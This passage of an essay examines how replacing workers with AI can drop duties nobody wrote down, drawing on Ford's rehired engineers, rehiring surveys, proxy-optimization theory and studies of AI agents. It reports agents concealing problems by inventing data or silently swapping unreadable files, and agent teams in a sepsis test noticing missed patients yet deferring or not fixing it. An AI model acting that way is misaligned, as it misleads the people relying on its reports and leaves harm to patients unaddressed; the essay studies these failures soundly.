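The person who did a duty was often also the person who reported trouble, so cutting the job could remove both the service and the source of information about it. Toll operators, for example, used to tell other offices about lines that had gone dead. If a telephone company replaced them with a machine that only connected calls, it would receive fewer fault reports, and a chart of those reports would make the network look more reliable.

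The duty is rarely needed. If it matters once in 200 cases, a pilot of 100 cases has about a 61% chance of including none where it matters. The employer would need about 600 cases for a 95% chance of seeing one. By then the machine may have been running for months and the former staff may have left. A single bad case also looks like bad luck, particularly if nobody remembers that someone used to prevent it.

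The cost may fall on another budget. When NHS 111 sent more ambulances, the extra spending appeared in the ambulance services' accounts. If the 12,000 in the example falls on a customer's family or a hospital, the department's books will correctly show a saving of 40 and omit the loss, so an audit of them would find no mistake.

Managers also build new measures around the new process. A company that installs a chatbot starts counting the conversations it finishes, and may stop keeping supervisors' notes about difficult customers. No figure then covers both periods, so nobody can compare them. Ordinary accounts can also hide losses. Holmstrom and Milgrom note that most accounting systems depreciate equipment on a fixed schedule based on its original cost. A neglected machine therefore loses value no faster on paper than one in good condition. Customers' goodwill is also hard to value, whereas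 a cut in wages appears in the next set of accounts.

A lack of complaints after a duty is cut is not evidence of a loss, because cutting a duty that nobody needed would produce no complaints either. Reversals are tempting evidence because employers who reverse a redesign at least say that something went wrong.

### Ford's experienced engineers

In June 2026, Ford came first among mainstream brands in JD Power's annual survey of problems in new vehicles, up from tenth the year before. Its executives partly credited experienced engineers. According to Transport Topics, Kumar Galhotra, the chief operating officer, said Ford had been relying "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. Charles Poon, who oversees vehicle hardware engineering, said Ford had mistakenly thought it could get a high-quality product just by introducing AI and feeding in its design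 requirements.

Design requirements are the written part of an engineer's knowledge. An engineer who has worked on several generations of a vehicle also knows which designs met every requirement and still failed. Some of this is probably tacit knowledge, which people use at work but cannot fully put into words. The Ford engineers now run mandatory weekly reviews to find likely failures before a design reaches the factory. According to a Ford release (2026), they are free from daily production schedules, so they have time to look for problems.

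Later accounts of what happened at Ford went further than what its executives admitted. *Ford Replaced Engineers With AI But Had To Hire Them Back Pretty Quickly* (Bradley, 2026) describes a company that replaced human inspectors with AI and then changed course. Ford's Poon said only that the company had not paid enough attention to the experience of its most knowledgeable engineers, which is different from dismissing them to make room for software. Ford's release gave the number of engineers as roughly 300, while later reports gave 350. *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that the hiring took three years and that some of the engineers came from suppliers. *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants* (Bussewitz, 2026) says that Ford "hired or promoted" them, so some may never have left.

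Ford also kept its AI. A spokesperson told Bussewitz that AI had been "an important part of our quality gains" and was powerful when combined with the teams' technical expertise. By late 2025 the company had 900 AI-powered cameras looking for defects during manufacturing, according to Bradley. Ford hired the engineers partly to improve the AI tools, which Poon said needed training by the most experienced people. Rogelberg adds that the engineers also train junior staff.

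The ranking cannot show how much the engineers contributed. DBusiness' *Ford Tops JD Power Initial Quality Study for First Time Since 2010* reports that Ford had 41 fewer problems per 100 vehicles than the year before, the largest improvement among mainstream brands. But Ford had also merged its engineering, manufacturing, supply and quality teams into one organization in 2023 and replaced about two thirds of its senior industrial leaders. Better software and infotainment accounted for part of the gain. Quality also improved across the industry that year, in nine of the survey's ten categories (JD Power, 2026). *Ford rehires hundreds of employees as AI strategy backfires* (Sunil, 2026) adds that Ford remained the most recalled carmaker in the United States, although executives blamed this on older problems.

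Ford's experience is still useful evidence, because senior managers who had good reason to praise their own technology said that written requirements had not been enough. The managers did not publish a comparison of designs reviewed with and without the engineers, which would have shown how much difference the reviews made.

### Surveys of rehiring

Two surveys from 2026 seem to show that such reversals are common. SHL, which sells tests for assessing employees, found that 19.1% of its American respondents said AI had replaced them and their employer had later asked them back. The figure for the United States and Britain together was 16%, according to Hong (2026), in *‘AI rebounding’*.

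The 19.1% behind the headline of Hong's article is a share of all the Americans surveyed, including those whom AI never replaced. It therefore doesn't measure how many replaced workers are asked back, although the headline presents it as nearly 20% of them. SmarterArticles' *AI Rebounding* (2026) explains that the survey asked about invitations to return, which some people would have declined, and covered 2,036 employed adults. It therefore left out anyone still unemployed after losing a job to AI.

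The American figure is also hard to believe if taken literally. About 160 million people are employed in the United States, so 19.1% would be roughly 30 million. Hong also cites the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas, which recorded 54,836 announced job cuts that employers attributed to AI in 2025 and 121,401 in the first ten months of 2026, or about 176,000 in total. Many employers cut jobs without announcing it or mentioning AI, but that could hardly explain a gap of more than 100-fold. Some respondents may have counted a change of duties or the loss of a few shifts as being replaced.

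The other survey is from Robert Half, a staffing firm. Hong reports that among US hiring managers whose organizations had eliminated positions because of AI, 32% said they later had to restore the same or similar roles. Respondents could evidently give more than one reason:

| Reason for restoring roles | Share of those managers |
|---|---|
| The work needed institutional knowledge or context | 40% |
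| It involved managing relationships | 39% |
| Business demand had grown | 39% |
| It needed more human oversight and quality control than expected | 38% |

Three of these reasons suggest the employer had misunderstood the job. Growing demand does not, because a company with more customers may need more staff even if its software works perfectly. The question was also about roles, not the people in them, so a restored role may have gone to someone new.

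Robert Half's *The AI hiring paradox* reports that 3 in 10 employers eliminated positions after adopting AI and later restored them, which sounds like a share of all employers. That would be surprising, because TechSpot's *The AI boomerang effect* (2026) cites a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders in which only 20% had reduced their headcount at all. It is more plausible that a third of the employers that made cuts later restored the positions. About two thirds would then not have restored them, either because they did not need the roles or because they had not noticed or admitted a problem.

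Both sponsors benefit from the conclusion that employers cut too quickly. SHL sells ways to assess the people a company already has, and Robert Half's article ends by offering its staffing services. This gives them a reason to ask questions that make reversals look common and to publicize the answers, though their figures may still be accurate.

Personnel records give a less dramatic picture. Visier, a workforce data company, examined 2.4 million employees at 142 companies and found that about 5.3% of laid-off staff later returned to the same employer. Axios' *"Boomerang" hires suggest AI layoffs aren't sticking* (2025) reports that the rate had been fairly stable since 2018 but rose recently for unclear reasons. These records cover layoffs of every kind, so they don't give a rate for AI layoffs, but they show that companies were rehiring people long before the current wave of AI. An employer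 may also blame AI for a cut it made to save money, which HRD's *When AI redundancies backfire* describes as "AI washing". If that employer hires again when its finances improve, the rehiring is not evidence of what the software could or couldn't do.

Another objection is that published cases are selected for failure, because a company that rehires its staff makes a better story than one whose software does the job. When surveys ask about success, respondents do report it. In one that Careerminds published, 21.4% of respondents said AI had fully replaced the eliminated roles without operational problems, and 66.1% said it had successfully replaced some of them. Only 12.3% said the layoffs had caused more problems than they solved, although about a third reported losing critical skills. Careerminds has a commercial interest in layoffs, since it helps employers manage them.

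This objection is right about the news reports, so a failure rate can't be estimated from them. But some failures also stay hidden. Lucy Beaumont of SHL told Bussewitz that companies do not always publicize reversing their cuts, partly because shareholders may have liked the cuts. The human resources staff who answered the Careerminds survey could report only the problems that had reached them, and a family harmed by a missed duty would have had no reason to call them. Nobody knows whether the hidden failures outnumber the unreported successes.

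Studies that choose their cases before anyone knows the outcome avoid both problems. The Manchester slide trial, the Swedish mammography trial and the Alibaba packing experiment all did this, and only the Manchester trial found the new way of working clearly worse.

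## AI agents in whole roles and the duties nobody stated

The software in those trials did one task, such as scoring a mammogram or choosing a box, and people did the rest of the job. An AI agent can take over the whole role. Suppose a landlord has an agent answer tenants' emails and book repairs, and its instructions cover response times, approved contractors and spending limits. A tenant writes that the kitchen light flickers whenever someone upstairs has a shower. A good human assistant would suspect water in the wiring, tell the tenant to leave the light off and call an electrician that day. An agent that did only what its instructions required would book the next free appointment.

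The specification gap here consists of the warning and the urgency, which the tenant needs but the agent's instructions leave out. The agent may still warn the tenant, because language models learn from a vast amount of human writing, including plenty about water and electricity. What happens to an unlisted duty therefore depends on how agents handle matters their instructions don't cover.

### How people fill the gaps in a contract

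Employers do not give people complete instructions either. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) draw on the economics and law of contracts to explain why contracts between people are "usually, and maybe necessarily, incomplete". A complete contract would set the worker's reward for every action in every possible situation. Nobody can think of all those situations, and working out the terms takes time and money. Some things that matter cannot be observed or proved in court, and the parties may prefer to leave a point open until they know more. Even a simple agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

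Designers run into the same obstacles when they write a reward function, the formula that scores an AI system's behavior. In one of the paper's examples, a robot earns a reward for each box it carries across an empty room. Later someone puts a vase of water in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because nothing in the reward function penalizes this. A person paid on the same written terms would walk around the vase, because their contract also has implied terms that come from law, custom and common sense. Someone who ignores those terms may lose the job, feel ashamed or have to pay for the vase. NHS Employers had an implied term of this kind in mind when it warned that withdrawing goodwill might breach a contract.

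Adding a rule about vases would not solve the problem. The boxes might hold equipment that doctors urgently need for injured patients, and then nobody would mind a broken vase. Or the vase might be sacred to those patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield therefore argue that an AI system needs a substitute for the human ability to predict what a community would consider wrong, and must count predicted disapproval against an action.

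They also suggest rewarding a system for wider results. Software that labels photographs on a social network could be rewarded for the network's growth and advertising revenue, both of which would suffer if it gave people offensive labels. This would cover some duties that nobody had listed. But it would not protect a duty whose neglect harms outsiders, such as a customer's family, because that harm doesn't affect the company's results.

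### Optimizing part of what matters

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, work out how much harm an incomplete goal can do. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, and the machine's goal counts only some of them. Two functions describe the rest:

- U(s) is the true value of a state of the world, s. It rises with every attribute.
- C(s) ≤ 0 is the limit on resources. C also rises with every attribute, so once the resources run out, more of one thing means less of another.

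The machine pushes its own goal, the proxy, as high as it can. If this process settles, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its lowest possible level. If one of them were still above its minimum, the machine could score higher by moving some resources from it to something included in the proxy.

Leaving an attribute out of the proxy may be harmless if the attribute matters little or cannot fall far. The main theorem gives conditions under which it does harm. First, for every level of value u, the achievable states worth at least u must form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Roughly, any large enough change to the world must be either impossible or bad. Second, at least one attribute outside the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimizing any continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it counts will eventually push true value below u, whichever algorithm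 the machine uses. Without the compactness condition, the guarantee fails for at least some proxies.

An example, which is not from the paper, illustrates the theorem. Ten units of effort are split between listed work, x, and unlisted duties, y. True value is ln x + ln y, where ln is the natural logarithm, but the proxy counts only x. The first units of each kind of effort add the most true value, which falls without limit as either kind approaches zero.

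| Listed work (x) | Unlisted duties (y) | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 2.77 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.77 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | −4.61 |

The proxy and the true value both rise from the first row to the second, so an employer who ran a trial at this stage would see a success. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the true value falls, dropping without limit as y approaches zero.

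The collapse depends on how low y can go. If something keeps y at 2 or more, the machine stops at 8 and 2, which is no worse than the starting point. The total falls below zero only if y falls below about 0.1. A law that requires trucking companies to inspect their cargo sets such a minimum for one duty.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. In the first, the machine leaves everything outside the proxy unchanged, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain. They admit this is difficult when the things to leave alone are many and unknown. In the second, a person revises the goal at regular intervals, choosing the attributes where another unit of resources adds the most value. In the example, a unit adds about 1/x if spent on x and about 1/y if spent on y. When x is 2 and y is 8, these values are 0.5 and 0.125, so the person asks for more x. When x and y are both 5, the values are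 equal, and the person stops the machine.

Revising the goal works only if the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person checks. If the machine might behave in the worst possible way, the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately. The person also has to notice that y is running short, and in a redesigned workplace, the employee who would have noticed may have left when the machine arrived.

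### Where language models may escape the theorem

Agents built on language models may not meet the theorem's assumptions. The proof assumes a goal that gives no weight to the missing attributes, but a model trained on text about how people feel about broken vases may well give some weight to avoiding them. Even a little weight makes a large difference. Suppose the machine in the example maximizes ln x + 0.1 × ln y, which gives unlisted duties a tenth of their proper weight. It would choose an x of about 9.09 and a y of about 0.91, for a true value of 2.11, which is well below 3.22 but not a collapse.

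The machine in the theorem also never stops optimizing, whereas an agent that books a repair stops once the repair is booked. Many unlisted duties hardly compete with listed work for resources. Adding a sentence to tell the landlord that a tenant sounded confused takes almost none, so an agent gains almost nothing by leaving it out.

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026), a later theoretical paper, proves that however closely a proxy must match human values, any room for error allows some proxy that leads to catastrophe. But the catastrophic proxy in the proof is artificial, and the paper predicts, without proof, that the most natural proxies will serve people well if the required match is close. Mathematics alone cannot show which kind of proxy a trained model resembles. Even an agent that knows what people want may not act on it, as the latest experiment with teams of agents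 shows.

### Nine agents and a sepsis test

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, November 2026) compared single AI agents with teams of agents. One assignment was to write software that decides which intensive care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 synthetic patient records, and the researchers tested the software on 100 more, of which 28 were sepsis cases. Treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal.

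The agents had instructions to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and to spend no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Meeting both goals was impossible because the budget was enough to treat only 14 of the 100 patients, half the number with sepsis. The agents had to decide which goal to prioritize.

In some runs, one agent did all the work. In others, a manager agent divided it into eight parts and gave each to a separate coding agent. All nine used the same model, and the coding agents could not message one another. The researchers ran each arrangement about 30 times with each of five Anthropic models. They also tried several changes to the team, including naming one coding agent as safety lead. The lead had to make sure the finished system met the safety goal and had authority to change any file.

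| Model | Sepsis cases caught by a team, compared with one agent | Change when the team had a safety lead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | −59 points | +79 points |
| Opus 4.7 | −36 points | +23 points |
| Opus 4.6 | −35 points | +38 points |
| Opus 4.1 | −5 points | −1 point |
| Sonnet 4.6 | −1 point | +16 points |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap between its teams and the model working alone. On average, the teams missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients.

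The original instructions included the safety goal, so the duty became unlisted only when the manager divided the work. Each coding agent had a part of the program to write, and none was assigned to run the whole program on patient records to see whom it missed, much as covering for a sick principal in Nova Scotia's schools was part of neither of two jobs.

Srinivasan and colleagues had a language model read the transcript of every run to find out where the duty was lost. The model recorded whether any agent had tested the complete program, found that it was missing patients, and tried to fix it. It had to support each judgment with a quotation. Teams found the harm in an average of 27% of runs. Some agents that found it wrote that another agent should deal with it, or argued that it did not need fixing. Others finished their own part without mentioning it. The researchers call the general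 pattern diffusion of responsibility, a psychology term for bystanders leaving an emergency to one another.

Across all five models, the share of sepsis cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams. Adjusting for testing, finding harm and attempting a fix reduced the difference to 4 points. This suggests that diffusion of responsibility explains most of the gap, but does not prove it, because the researchers observed these behaviors rather than assigning them. It is also not possible to cleanly separate failing to notice from failing to act using these figures, since an agent could attempt a fix only after finding the problem.

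Naming a safety lead raised the share of cases caught by 26 points on average. Telling all eight coding agents that each was personally responsible did not reliably help, and neither did having them review one another's work. Having the manager write a safety document before dividing the work raised the share caught by 15 points. Combining the document with a safety lead was the most dependable arrangement and raised it by 32 points.

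A safety lead helped much less on the second assignment, in which agents recommended 50 news articles from a set of 90, half of them misinformation. They had to limit misinformation while attracting as many views as possible. Teams did about 12 points worse than single agents, and adding a safety lead recovered only 1.5 points, which could be chance. The lead and the document together recovered 8.5 points. Teams found the harm in only 7% of these runs, and diffusion of responsibility explained much less of the gap.

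The third assignment was to write consulting proposals, some for clients with plans such as evading sanctions. Another model judged the proposals from teams using Opus 4.1 to be less ethical than those Opus 4.1 wrote alone. Adding an independent ethics lead raised the teams' ratings above those of the model working alone.

Srinivasan and colleagues treat the single agent's decisions as the standard, which a hospital might dispute. Software that treated every patient would catch every case of sepsis but be very expensive, and the safety score does not count unnecessary treatment. The researchers also accept that staying within an assigned task is often sensible, because an agent that rewrites other agents' work uninvited can cause harm. They tested only Anthropic's models.

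With those limits, the experiment suggests that replacing one person with a team of specialized agents carries a risk that using a single agent would partly avoid. Dividing work among agents can split a strong bundle, as dividing it among people can.

### Code that passes its tests

Programming offers a direct way to measure unstated requirements, because automatic tests and human reviewers can judge the same work. The tests check whether a change to a program does what it should. Maintainers, who look after a shared program and decide whether to accept the change, also want it to be readable, follow the project's conventions and leave unrelated parts alone.

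*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, June 2026) presents a benchmark of 150 programming tasks that relies on agents to work out some of the unstated duties for themselves. More than 20 maintainers wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. The agents get a project's general guidelines on testing and style, but the task descriptions are only a third as long as those in a comparable benchmark. A solution scores zero if it fails any criterion the maintainer considers essential.

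The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on the full set and 13.4% on the 50 hardest tasks. In one of its failures, it had to create a single function for printing warnings and use it throughout a program. When a warning ran over several lines, Opus 4.8 sent the first line through the new function and printed the others directly. The message looks the same to a user today, but if somebody later changes the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there. The maintainer wanted a programmer who would anticipate this problem without being told.

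These scores are weak evidence about current agents. Cognition now uses version 2.0 of the benchmark on its public leaderboard, according to *FrontierCode 1.1*, a description by the independent research group Epoch AI. Cognition created the benchmark and also sells a coding agent. The score on the hardest 50 tasks is low partly because Cognition grouped them for their difficulty. The benchmark does indicate how much work it takes to write down unstated standards, since the maintainers spent more than 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total.

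For *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, had four maintainers from three projects review 296 AI-written pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes). The maintainers did not know whether a person or a machine had written each one. They would have rejected roughly half of the changes that had passed the tests.

Maintainers are not consistent judges, however. They also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, and approved only 68% of them. After adjusting for this, METR still found that the agents' success rate was 24 percentage points lower when maintainers judged the work than when tests did. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, which fits the idea of an unstated standard. Others broke different parts of the program or did not solve the problem, which are faults the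 tests should have caught.

METR does not see the gap as a limit on what agents can do. Each agent had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and try again, and better instructions could probably fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025. OpenAI has warned that tests taken from real projects can reject valid solutions, because programmers wrote them to check one particular change. But when maintainers looked at a small sample of changes that had failed their tests, they found a valid one for only one of 27 problems.

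In METR's *Research Update* (2025), an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large projects and passed the tests in 38% of its attempts. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the results, including four that had passed, and found none ready to use. The four that had passed all lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor or missing documentation.

The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish the changes that had passed. The original programmers had taken 1.3 hours per task, so the agent could still have saved time if someone noticed what was missing. The two projects are unusually strict, and a small internal tool might need little of this documentation.

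### Admitting that something went wrong

An employee who cannot open a file usually tells whoever sent it. Few job descriptions mention this duty, but the people who use the work rely on it. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 people with four agent systems on 16 tasks, such as checking attendance data and designing a company's web page. The agents were at least 88% faster and cost over 90% less, but their work was worse, and they sometimes concealed problems instead of reporting them. Some made up plausible data. Others could not read a file the user had supplied, so they searched for a different one and used that.

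An invented figure can do more harm than a blank, because a reader who sees a blank knows that someone still has to find the number. The employer loses both the work of finding it and the escalation that would have led a person to do that work. Software can escalate well when its makers design it to, as Klarna's chatbot did with questions its documents didn't cover.

Wang and colleagues tested agents that used models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, so those agents' mistakes may no longer be typical. The more recent sepsis experiment shows that some newer agents finish their part without raising a problem they have found. The researchers did not record whether agents invented data, so the experiment does not show whether newer models still do this.

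The same study found that checking an agent's work can become a new duty. Workers who used AI as an aid within their usual way of working were 24.3% faster, but those who had it automate parts of the work were 17.7% slower, largely because they had to check and correct the results. An employer who counts only the agent's time would miss this extra work.

### Preferences that people cannot put into words

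If agents miss what nobody states, employers could try to state more. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured how far that can go. In October 2026 they released 317 million human judgments on 2.8 million texts, including whether a project accepted a code change, a conference accepted a paper, or editors put an article on their homepage.

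For each of 42 prediction tasks, the researchers built three models to predict the judgments:

1. One used only checks that a computer program can run, such as how many failing tests a code change fixed.
2. Another could also use written criteria, which a language model applied. For a research paper, one criterion might be whether it compares its method with suitable alternatives.
3. The last learned directly from the texts and the judgments, with the criteria as an optional aid.

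If the model that learns directly predicts better than the one with written criteria, people are rewarding something the criteria leave out. The researchers used four methods to search for criteria and estimated the value of any they had missed, so that they would not mistake an incomplete search for tacit knowledge.

In coding, mathematics, journalism and law, written criteria captured at least 85% of what could be predicted. In the other fields, including creative writing and peer review, they captured 61% to 85%. The gap tended to be larger when more people took part in the judgment. The more a model emphasized the stated criteria, the more of the unstated preference it lost. Emphasizing the unstated part did not have the opposite effect.

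This could matter for training, because developers improve models largely with written principles, scoring criteria and automatic checks. If the result carries over to agents, rewarding the listed duties more strongly would weaken the unlisted ones, much as Holmstrom and Milgrom predicted for workers on bonuses. That is still a guess, because Spangher and colleagues studied predictions about texts, not agents at work, and they do not claim to have shown that the gap consists of tacit knowledge. A preference also differs from a duty, since nobody is worse off if a machine fails to learn why one joke got more votes than another.

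The findings are partly encouraging for automation. An editor or a lawyer can put most of what they look for into words, and a model can learn some of the rest from examples, as the winning program in Amazon's routing contest did from the order of drivers' stops. But a model can learn this way only if there are records of people's judgments. Software projects record whether they accepted a code change, while no bank has thousands of recorded judgments on whether a clerk should have asked a nervous caller who else was on the line.

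### Could agents keep more duties than people did?

The comparison so far may be unfair to agents, because people also neglect unlisted duties. In the invented example from the discussion of costs, a duty mattered in one case in 200 and was then worth 12,000. A person who did it half the time added 30 per case on average. Suppose an agent checks every case for this situation, recognizes it 90% of the time, and costs an extra 1 per case. It would add a net 53 per case, so the employer would gain from automating the unlisted duty as well as the listed work.

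An employer can also describe a new duty to an agent once, and every copy receives the instruction the same day, whereas training 100 clerks takes time and some will forget. Agents also leave full records, so Srinivasan and colleagues could analyze 1,054 runs of the sepsis assignment and identify those in which an agent found patients at risk and did nothing. Hardly any employer could do that with its staff. Such records could remove one of the main reasons lost duties go unnoticed, which is that the person who did the work was also the one who reported trouble.

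The benefit of checking every case depends on the number of false alarms. In 10,000 cases, the duty in the example matters 50 times, and the agent finds 45 of them. If it also raises a false alarm in 5% of the other cases, it produces about 500 false alarms, or 11 for each real one. If a person spends 100 worth of time looking into each alarm, the total cost is about 54,000, far less than the 540,000 saved.

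But an agent that looked for 50 different problems with the same error rate would raise two or three false alarms per case, and people would soon stop reading them. It would need an error rate of about 0.1% for each problem to limit false alarms to one case in 20. An experienced clerk may look for fewer things but raise the alarm only when something seems seriously wrong.

Agents given the same instruction also share its omissions. Among 100 clerks, some will do a duty that nobody taught them, and a manager may notice that their customers have fewer problems. If 100 copies of one agent all leave the duty out, the manager has no better result to compare against. Telling agents about a duty may not be enough. In the sepsis experiment, instructing every coding agent to take responsibility for safety did not reliably work, while giving one of them the job and the authority usually did.

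Full records help only if someone knows what to look for. The model that read the sepsis transcripts worked from a definition of harm and a count of the patients each program had missed. An employer who has never heard of a duty has no such definition or count, and could store every transcript for years without discovering that the duty had been dropped.

Agents are therefore most likely to do better than people at duties that someone can name and for which the agent already receives the information it needs. The landlord's agent could check every email for signs of water near wiring, including those that arrive while a human assistant would be asleep. But it works only from emails, whereas an assistant who visited the building might notice that an elderly tenant who never writes has stopped collecting her mail.

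## Finding the unlisted duties before the handover

If the landlord knows that the assistant watches for uncollected mail, a neighbor can take over that duty when the agent takes over the emails. But the landlord has to find out while the assistant is still there.

Chemical companies face the same problem with more at stake. In 1992, fires at Hickson & Welch in Castleford, England, killed five employees during the cleaning of a vessel that contained potentially unstable sludge. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, notes that a recent reorganization had left inexperienced team leaders to organize the cleaning under an overworked area manager. According to the Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements*, HSE has seen companies cut staff and change people's roles without considering how this might affect safety. HSE's *Why is organisational change an issue?* advises companies to identify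 all key tasks and responsibilities and make sure they transfer to the new organization.

Hospitals, laboratories and researchers have worked out partial methods for identifying duties that nobody wrote down, and these methods can be combined into a seven-step procedure. The evidence is stronger for some of the steps than for the sequence as a whole.

### Seven steps

1. Watch the work, and have workers comment on recordings of it. An observer can see what the job description leaves out, and the worker can explain what the observer cannot see, as telephone operators did when they commented on their own tapes. Suppose the landlord's assistant stops for a minute over an ordinary email. Watching the recording later, the assistant explains that this tenant never complains, so even a mild complaint means something is badly wrong. Recordings are less useful if nothing unusual happens that week,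 or if people on camera follow the official procedure more closely than they normally would.

2. Log every departure from procedure. For a few months, workers note each time they skip, add or change a step, and why. Each entry marks a place where the written procedure did not fit, and a log can cover far more cases than an observer. Workers will stop making entries if managers use the log to discipline them. They may also leave out departures that have become so habitual that they no longer notice them.

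3. Ask the people who receive the work what they rely on. Some duties fall between two roles, and only the person on the receiving end would miss them. The landlord could ask tenants and electricians when the assistant last warned them about something. People easily overlook help they have never had to request, though. The Baltimore doctors, for example, hardly noticed that they had stopped visiting the radiologists. Others who benefit, such as an elderly tenant's daughter, may not be on anyone's list of people to ask.

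4. Run the old and new ways in parallel. Both handle the same cases for a time, and somebody compares the results. This can reveal duties that nobody remembered to mention. The comparison must include cases in which the new system found nothing wrong, because a missed duty would be among them. Staff can spoil the trial by quietly correcting the machine's mistakes before anyone counts them. And since only one of the two decisions can take effect in each case, nobody learns what the other would have led to.

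5. Withdraw people in stages. The employer starts with cases where a mistake would do little harm, and keeps someone who knows the old way within reach. Some duties become visible only when nobody does them, and at this point a person can still step in. But the remaining staff may cover for colleagues who have gone, so the change looks harmless until the last of them leaves.

6. Assign each duty to a person or a machine, or record a decision to drop it. This has to happen before the last person leaves. Giving a duty to a whole team is risky, as the sepsis experiment showed when naming a safety lead worked better than telling every agent to take responsibility. The person named also needs the time and authority to do it. A written decision to drop a duty gives people something to reverse if it turns out to be wrong.

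7. Audit again later. The work changes, and a rule that made sense at the handover can become pointless or too narrow. An audit that relies only on the new system's records will miss duties those records have no place for, so the auditor should go back to the people in step 3.

### How many cases to watch

Suppose a duty matters in a fraction p of cases. The chance that it doesn't matter in a single case is 1 − p, so the chance that it matters in none of n cases is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the duty at least once is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

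| How often the duty matters | Cases needed for a 95% chance of seeing it | Chance that a 200-case pilot misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 20 cases | 59 | Less than 0.01% |
| Once in 200 | 598 | 37% |
| Once in 1,000 | 2,995 | 82% |
| Once in 10,000 | 29,956 | 98% |

As a rule of thumb, an observer needs to watch about 3,000 cases to be fairly sure of seeing a duty that comes up once in 1,000, or three times the average gap between occurrences. That means 25 hours of recordings if each case is a half-minute phone call, or about a year and a half of one person's work if each case takes an hour. Muller's team analyzed 500 directory assistance calls, which gave them a 92% chance of seeing a duty needed once in 200 calls but only a 39% chance for one needed once in 1,000.

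Real observation will usually do worse than this. The formula assumes cases are independent, but many duties come in clusters. Someone who watched 3,000 repair requests in July would learn nothing about frozen pipes, and would do better to spread the same number over a year. An observer can also see a duty without recognizing it. If that happens half the time, 3,000 cases give only a 78% chance of finding a once-in-1,000 duty.

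A job may also have many rare duties. If it has 20, each needed once in 1,000 cases, an observer who watches 3,000 cases has a 95% chance of seeing any particular one but only about a 36% chance of seeing them all. On average, the observer would miss one.

Experienced workers have already seen far more cases than any observer will. An assistant who has handled 2,000 requests a year for ten years has probably met a once-in-1,000 problem about 20 times. Asking workers about unusual cases therefore takes much less time than waiting for those cases to come up, although people tend to forget the less dramatic ones.

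### When a blood sample needs a person

After machines took over blood counts, laboratories had to decide which duties to keep for people. An analyzer counts the red cells, white cells and platelets in a sample. For some samples, someone also needs to examine a smear, a drop of blood spread on a glass slide and stained, under a microscope. The smear may show malaria parasites, or immature cells called blasts that can be a sign of leukemia. Examining a smear for every sample would use up much of the time the analyzer saves, but laboratories had little agreement on which samples needed it.

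In spring 2002 Berend Houwen, the founder of a professional society for laboratory hematology called ISLH, invited 20 experts to settle the question. Barnes and colleagues (2005), in *The international consensus group for hematology review*, report that the experts drew up 83 rules, tested them in 15 laboratories and consolidated them into 41. ISLH's *Consensus Guidelines* has the full list, which includes these:

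- Staff examine a smear from every newborn's first sample.
- They examine a patient's first sample if it has fewer than 4,000 or more than 30,000 white cells per microliter.
- They examine a first sample if the analyzer flags possible blasts. If the flag appears again within a few days of a confirmed result and the white cell count has not jumped, the laboratory can follow its own procedure.
- If the red cells are of normal or large size but their hemoglobin is unusually dilute, staff investigate whether fluid from an intravenous drip got into the sample.

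An experienced technician might well have suspected the drip without being told to. Once the suspicion became a rule, a new technician could act on it too.

For the test, each laboratory was to collect about 1,000 of its usual samples, including 200 repeat samples from the same patients. Staff examined a smear from every sample, whether or not a rule called for it. This was a lot of extra work, but it was the only way to count the abnormal samples that the rules missed. The laboratories also agreed on what made a smear abnormal. For example, any sign of malaria was enough, but misshapen red cells counted only if the abnormality was at least moderate.

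| | Abnormal smear | Normal smear |
|---|---|---|
| A rule called for a check | 1,483 | 2,476 |
| No rule called for a check | 386 | 8,953 |

The rules missed 386 of the 1,869 abnormal samples, or 21%. ISLH reports the missed samples as 2.9% of the total, which is a smaller figure because most of the samples were normal. In return, laboratories could skip the check for 70% of all samples, and about 96% of the skipped samples were normal. The experts refined the rules after seeing the results, so the rules may do slightly worse on new samples.

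The rules missed 21% of the abnormal samples. The table does not separate serious findings from minor ones, so some of the 386 patients may have lost little and others a great deal. Beckman Coulter, which makes blood analyzers, paid for the experts' meeting and had an interest in rules that made its machines practical. But the laboratories measured what they would lose before they adopted the rules and published the result, so a laboratory that finds 21% too high can add rules or check more smears.

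ISLH strongly urges laboratories to test each rule on their own patients first. Vaughan, Alli and colleagues (2018), in *Assessment of International Consensus Group for Haematology smear review rules among patients*, tested the rules on 153 samples from malaria patients in Johannesburg. The rules flagged 132 cases for a check, including every patient with severe malaria, but missed 21. Fourteen of those 21 had near-normal blood counts, so there was little to trigger the rules. A laboratory in a country with hardly any malaria might never discover this weakness.

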